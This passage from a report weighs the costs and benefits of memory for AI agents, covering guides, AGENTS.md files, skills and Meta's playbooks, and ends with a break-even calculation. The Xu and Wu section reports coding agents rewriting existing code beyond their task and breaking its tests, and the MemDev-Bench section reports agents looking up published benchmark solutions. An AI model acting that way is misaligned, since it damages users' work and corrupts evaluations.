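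In the island study, one agent was among the weakest tower builders, although it knew how to make extra blocks. Its notes contained the false belief that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. Cloos and colleagues read the notes and identified this belief as a likely cause. They erased it and ran the agent again, without retraining the model, and its towers became significantly taller. Reading the notes let them pick out one belief among many to remove, but they needed the second run to confirm that it was a cause.

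Saved versions of the guide help in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent starts sending far too many orders to finance one Tuesday. An employee can compare Monday's guide with Tuesday's, see which lines changed, and give the agent the same orders with each version. If only Tuesday's guide causes the problem, restoring the changed lines one at a time will show which one is responsible. If the agent behaves the same with both, the employee can check whether the website or the model has changed.

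## Whether the memory repays its upkeep

Writing the purchasing guide, comparing its versions and restoring lines all take time. The company could instead give the agent no memory and let it explore the site afresh for each order. The agent could also search the original sources, such as finance's memos and records of past orders, whenever it needs a fact. Or software could load the whole history into a long context window. The guide is worth maintaining only if it beats the best of these alternatives after accounting for the time and money each requires. A stale guide may be no better than having no memory, as the TEPA tests showed.

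### Searching the history or loading all of it

*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares plain search of past conversations with six systems that turn conversations into summaries, facts or linked notes. The same model, Qwen3-30B, wrote the memories and answered the questions. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks, with each memory system in its original set-up.

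| Method | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Search of all messages, weaker search model | 63.2% | 56.2% |
| Search of all messages, stronger search model | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Best of the six memory systems | 64.0% (LightMem) | 53.9% (MemoryBank) |

A developer who compared LightMem only with the weaker search on LongMemEval-S could have reported a small win, but LightMem scored 14 points lower than search with the stronger model.

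Plain search also did better overall when every method had the same search model and the same space in the context window. On the 72 LongMemEval-S questions about facts that had changed, where upkeep ought to help most, plain search scored 88.9% and the best memory system scored 79.2%. Memory did better at recognising that the history contained no answer, but by only two questions out of 30. Some systems had lost the necessary information while building their memories, and others had kept it but failed to find it. Building the memory for one conversation could take hours.

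No person corrected any of these stores, so the study tests automatic summarising, not a guide that an expert maintains. Search also can't find what nobody has written down, which could include the head of purchasing's knowledge that Norda is preferred only for hardware.

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) likewise reports that an agent that keeps its full history and searches it by text matching had the highest average accuracy over five tasks. The agent uses the paper's own method, so this result is weaker evidence than Zhou and colleagues' comparison of other people's systems.

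Loading the whole history did badly in the table, but the model was fairly small and the software cut each history off at 100,000 tokens. A stronger model may do better, at a higher price. In *CTXAgent* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had a success rate of 96.6% with both a 200,000-token window and a million-token window. The smaller window cost $7.20 and the larger one $17.04, though each was run only once.

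*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) calculates when extracting facts once becomes cheaper than supplying the whole history at every turn of a conversation. The break-even point is 13 turns for a history of 30,000 tokens and 9 turns for one of 500,000. With about 100,000 tokens, the totals after ten turns are $0.0568 for the memory and $0.0588 for the long context, a saving of a fifth of a cent. The calculation includes the cost of extraction only once, but a store whose facts change also has update costs.

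### What coding agents gain from their earlier work

In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested memory on real changes to software projects. The agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through 13 to 35 earlier tasks from the same project, some related to the new task and some not, while a memory system built a store. The researchers then froze the store and gave the agent the new task. The table covers 133 new tasks that the agent had usually failed in preliminary runs without memory.

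| What the agent received | Solved | Gained through memory | Lost through memory | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.3% | – | – | 185 |
| Notes from A-Mem, a memory system | 41.6% | 13.2% | 6.9% | 184 |
| Full records of the earlier tasks | 39.6% | 11.8% | 7.5% | 113 |

A-Mem raised the success rate from 35.3% to 41.6%. It added 13.2 points through new successes and lost 6.9 through new failures, or about one success lost for every two gained. Some gains and losses would occur by chance, because the agent doesn't solve the same tasks on every run. But Chen and colleagues trace most of the failures to agents that reused a memory without checking whether it applied.

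The full records cut the number of steps by almost 40%, probably because they preserved details of how the agent had worked that the condensed notes left out. (Full records also gave the best results in the cotomi Act study once they covered most kinds of task.) But the full records required about five times as many input tokens as A-Mem. These figures cover only the new task and exclude the work of building A-Mem's store.

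The researchers had to block websites where the agent could find published solutions. With no memory, the agent solved 93% of the full set of 344 tasks when it could visit those sites, and 73% when it had to work out the solutions itself. Looking up solutions spoils a benchmark, but an office agent should look up an answer if it can, and a memory adds little when the original source is that easy to find.

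### Instruction files

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is easier to set up than a memory system. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested such files on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from less well-known ones. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used fewer tasks but ran each three times, and also tested a wiki that the agent could open when needed. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and token use on small changes to ten projects. These three studies tested files in ordinary use, while *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) tested its own method of improving a file.

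| Study | Agent and model | Tasks | Success with a file | Cost or time with a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5), Codex (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini), Qwen Code (Qwen3-30B-Coder) | 438 | Model-written: down 0.5% and 2% on the two sets. Developer-written: up 2.4% | Model-written: cost up 20% and 23%. Developer-written: up to 19% |
| Khatri | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 15 | 55.6%, against 53.3% without | Little change, except in one project |
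| Khatri | Codex (GPT-5.5) | 17 | 56.9%, against 58.8% without | No clear change |
| Lulla and colleagues | Codex (GPT-5.2-Codex) | 124 | Not tested | Median time down 28.6%, output tokens down 16.6%, total tokens up 1.3% |
| Shepard and Albrecht | A fixed test agent (Qwen3.5-35B) | SWE-bench Verified | 28.3% with a basic file and 33.0% with a refined one, against 25.5% without | Not compared |

None of the changes in success in the first three rows is statistically significant. Later papers cite Gloaguen and colleagues for a loss of about 3%, but the paper's current figures don't establish one. The figures do show that files written by developers worked better than files written by a model. Khatri's study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. By its own simulation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect.

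A file full of correct information can fail to help even when agents follow its instructions. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost, but descriptions of a project's layout didn't help them reach the relevant code any sooner. Khatri examined near misses and found that the agents had usually made a design or programming mistake that no line in the file would have prevented.

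One project's file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and this warning did make a visible difference. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.67 times without it, and finished about 24% sooner. Only five tasks came from that project, and Khatri treats the finding as exploratory, but it makes sense that a warning saves time when the agent could otherwise learn the same thing only by waiting.

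The guidance in Shepard and Albrecht's study helped mostly by leading the agent to the right file and to a patch that the benchmark could test. About 59% of those patches were correct with or without guidance. The agent used a small model limited to 16,000 tokens of context, so it may have needed directions that a stronger agent could do without. Refining each project's guidance file took three to five rounds of about 22 model calls each, and guidance tuned for one model disrupted another.

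### Procedures written by people and by agents

Stored procedures have done better than general project descriptions. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested skills that could include scripts and reference material as well as written instructions. Curated skills raised the success rate in all 18 combinations of model and agent software, by 18 to 25 percentage points in three of them. When agents in those three wrote their own skills before starting, their success rates were 8 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

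*FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that procedures that agents wrote themselves used up context and turns on finance tasks without making answers more accurate. But in *SkillLift* (2026), skills written by people and by a model performed within 5.3 points of each other. Whether a procedure has been tested may matter more than who wrote it, since an agent that writes one in the middle of a task has no chance to find out whether it works.

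Even with curated skills, a company can easily misjudge which ones to keep. In *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 7,554 public SkillsBench trials, in which skills added about 16.6 points on average. Skills appeared to lower success on some tasks, but no single drop was statistically significant after correction for the number of tasks. They also found that four tasks had only placeholder skills and that one agent program had added 48 built-in skills to most of its runs.

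Zhang and Long then examined a rule that decides whether to use a skill based on how the agent scored without it. The rule seemed to add 2 to 3 points. But it seemed to add 4 to 7 points when they shuffled the labels showing which runs had used skills, which removed any real effect. A low score is partly bad luck, so the next score tends to be higher whatever the agent reads. If the purchasing agent fails three orders without E2 and then completes three with it, the company can't yet credit E2 with the improvement.

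### Meta's code guides and Auto-RecSys

In April 2026 Meta described 59 guides to one of its data-processing systems, which has more than 4,100 files. More than 50 specialised agent tasks produced the guides. Each guide has 25 to 35 lines of commands, important files and pitfalls. One pitfall is a set of values marked "deprecated" that nobody may delete, because older data still depends on them. Agents with the guides used about 40% fewer tool calls and tokens per task.

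That figure comes from Meta's preliminary tests on six tasks, and Meta doesn't report how often the agents succeeded with and without the guides. The figure also leaves out the work of producing the guides and running the automated checks every few weeks. At about 1,000 tokens each, the 59 guides together would fill nearly 6% of a million-token context window. Meta claims that all 59 take up less than 0.1% of a modern model's window, which is roughly true of a single guide.

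Meta argues that academic tests found no benefit because they used famous projects that models already knew from training, whereas its own code is private. This explains only part of the result, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 12 less well-known projects, and model-written files didn't help there either. Still, those projects were public, while much of what Meta's guides contain had never been written down before. E1 resembles Meta's case, since no model could know an invented company's approval threshold from training.

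Another Meta system, Auto-RecSys, runs experiments on the models that recommend content. In *Auto-RecSys*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the system's "playbook", a text file of working procedures and known mistakes that the agent reads at the start of a session and the system updates after each experiment. Over 31 experiments on one model, they counted the steps spent recovering from operational failures, such as choosing the wrong hardware.

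Recovery steps fell from an average of 4.0 per experiment at first to 1.3 in experiments 5 to 20. Engineers then changed the standard version of the model, and relearning the procedure meant repairs in all of the next five experiments. The last six experiments averaged 0.5 recovery steps, and five of them needed no repairs.

The system's developers did the counting, and they ran no comparison without a playbook. Some failures may have stopped because engineers improved the surrounding systems or later experiments were easier to run. But several kinds of failure disappeared after the playbook recorded a fix, as one would expect if the playbook helped. Many of the playbook's entries are prohibitions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which explicit prohibitions were the only rules that improved performance on their own, although rules chosen at random did about as well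 as curated ones.

### The price of an outdated file

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

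Both programs give the model the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Xu and Wu think the agents preferred the file because developers train models to prioritize instructions. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the code when the two disagree, raised the share of choices matching the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Codex stopped rewriting code, and every run passed its tests.

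The file was wrong in every project, so following the code was always right. If a team updated its file before converting the code, the same sentence would make the agent copy the old convention from the code. The purchasing agent could safely follow the site if a button differed from its description in E2, but the site might contain no information about the threshold in E1.

Outdated files are common. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company code repositories, which found that developers had never modified 73.8% of the AI configuration files after adding them. Some of those files may still be correct, but a company that budgets only for writing them leaves out the cost of keeping them up to date.

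### A break-even calculation

For one entry, the net value between two corrections is

*V* = *b* · *u* − (*w* + *c* + *e*) − *h* · *s*

Here *b* is the benefit each time the agent uses the correct entry, compared with the best alternative, and *u* is the number of such uses before the next change. Writing takes time *w*, checking takes *c* and the expert's help takes *e*. After the change, the agent uses the stale entry *s* times before somebody corrects it, and each use does harm *h*.

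The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose E2 saves staff an average of two minutes per order because fewer orders need rescuing. Each new version takes 15 minutes to write, 15 minutes to check and 30 minutes of an expert's time. A stale version wastes ten minutes per order. The company places 20 orders a week and takes a week to notice a change.

If the site changes once a year, 1,020 orders use the correct version and 20 use the stale one:

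2 × 1,020 − 60 − 10 × 20 = 1,780 minutes gained, or about 30 hours a year

If the site changes every two weeks, each version is right for 20 orders and wrong for the next 20:

2 × 20 − 60 − 10 × 20 = −220 minutes

With 26 changes a year, the company loses about 95 hours. The table shows what happens when one input changes and the rest stay the same.

| Change to one input | Stable site, hours per year | Fast-changing site, hours per year |
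|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | −95 |
| Upkeep takes half as long | +30 | −82 |
| The benefit per use doubles | +64 | −78 |
| The entry brings no benefit | −4 | −113 |
| Each stale use does half the harm | +31 | −52 |
| Somebody corrects the entry after one bad order | +33 | +3 |

On the stable site, the result depends on whether the entry helps, and the studies of instruction files show that it may not. Saving just 16 seconds per order would make up for the time the entry takes. On the fast-changing site, the result depends on how often the agent uses the entry after it goes stale. Even if upkeep took no time, there would still be a net loss, but catching the change at the first bad order would turn that loss into a small gain.

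A gate could catch it that quickly, and a fallback like SKILL.nb's could reduce the harm further, but both take work to maintain. Even with quick detection, the memory saves a net eight minutes per version on the fast-changing site (2 × 39 − 60 − 10). If updating the gate took ten minutes per version, the company would be better off letting the agent look for the button.

The company should do this calculation for each entry rather than for the whole guide. E1 could easily be worth an hour of an expert's time, because its threshold may stay the same for years and the agent can't work it out by looking at the site. The words "at the top right" in E2 may not be worth that much time.
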